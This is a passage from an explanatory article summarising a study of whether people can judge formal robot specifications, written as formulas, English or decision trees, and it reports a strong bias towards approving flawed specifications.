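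These were specifications of what robots may do, not descriptions of network components, but the task is much like checking whether a description guarantees something about a component's output on every input.

The researchers wrote the specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and when, in which F means "at some point" and G means "at every point". They presented each specification as a raw formula, English text or a decision tree. The English version translated every symbol into words, put each condition on its own line and indented nested conditions.

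Here is an invented specification for a game that lasts 20 steps:

F[0,20](at flag) ∧ F[0,20](at home) ∧ G[0,20](not at red)

In English, the formula reads: "At some point in steps 0 to 20, blue is at the flag. At some point in steps 0 to 20, blue is at home. At every point in steps 0 to 20, blue is not at a red robot." Both versions seem to describe how to win. But if blue starts at home, it meets the second condition before it moves, so it can go to the flag and stay there. The rule should require blue to be at home *after* it has been at the flag. The English has the same mistake as the formula, and putting the rule in words doesn't make the mistake easier to see.

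Sixty-two adults took part, including members of the public and people from formal methods research groups. They learned the notation, practised with all three formats and then judged 30 cases each. For each case, they chose whether the specification was valid, no plan could obey it, or blue could obey it and still lose. Participants earned more for correct answers.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would get 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would get about 50% (own arithmetic). The score may slightly understate people's ability, since a participant who knew a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

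The format had no significant effect on accuracy. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the three formats, but an even split would mean about 600 judgments of each, so a very large difference would probably have shown up. When the researchers asked participants afterwards, they still tended to prefer the English version.

The English was as specific as the formula, so the experiment compared words with symbols. It did not test looser prose, such as a typical label for a neuron.

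Participants were strongly biased towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The programmers who accepted half of the incorrect assertions showed a similar bias. Siu and colleagues also found this bias when they reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, who had asked people trained in a related logic whether a single sequence of events obeyed a formula. Those people did better overall, perhaps because they had only one sequence to consider, but they also had more training and only two possible answers.

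People more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher (rank correlation 0.28), but some of the 13 who rated themselves as familiar still did poorly. These 13 were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

Experts can bring everyday assumptions to a formal statement. In experiments described by Siu and colleagues, Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When a formula referred to real-world things, the computer scientists tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. Readers may make the same mistake with programs that have variable names such as `subject` or `year`, especially if the names came from an explainer's guess about what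 a component does.

Researchers have often claimed that formal statements are easy for people to interpret without testing this on others. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic, and none had tested them on people other than the authors. Their own results don't favour English over formal statements. Unaided readers could not reliably judge a property over all inputs from either one.

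Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example plans next to each specification, or asking which of several specifications is valid. A formal specification has an advantage here because a computer can search for a plan that obeys it and still loses. In the invented game, the computer could show blue walking to the flag and staying there. The person would then only have to judge that plan. Siu and colleagues didn't test whether this kind of help improves people's accuracy.
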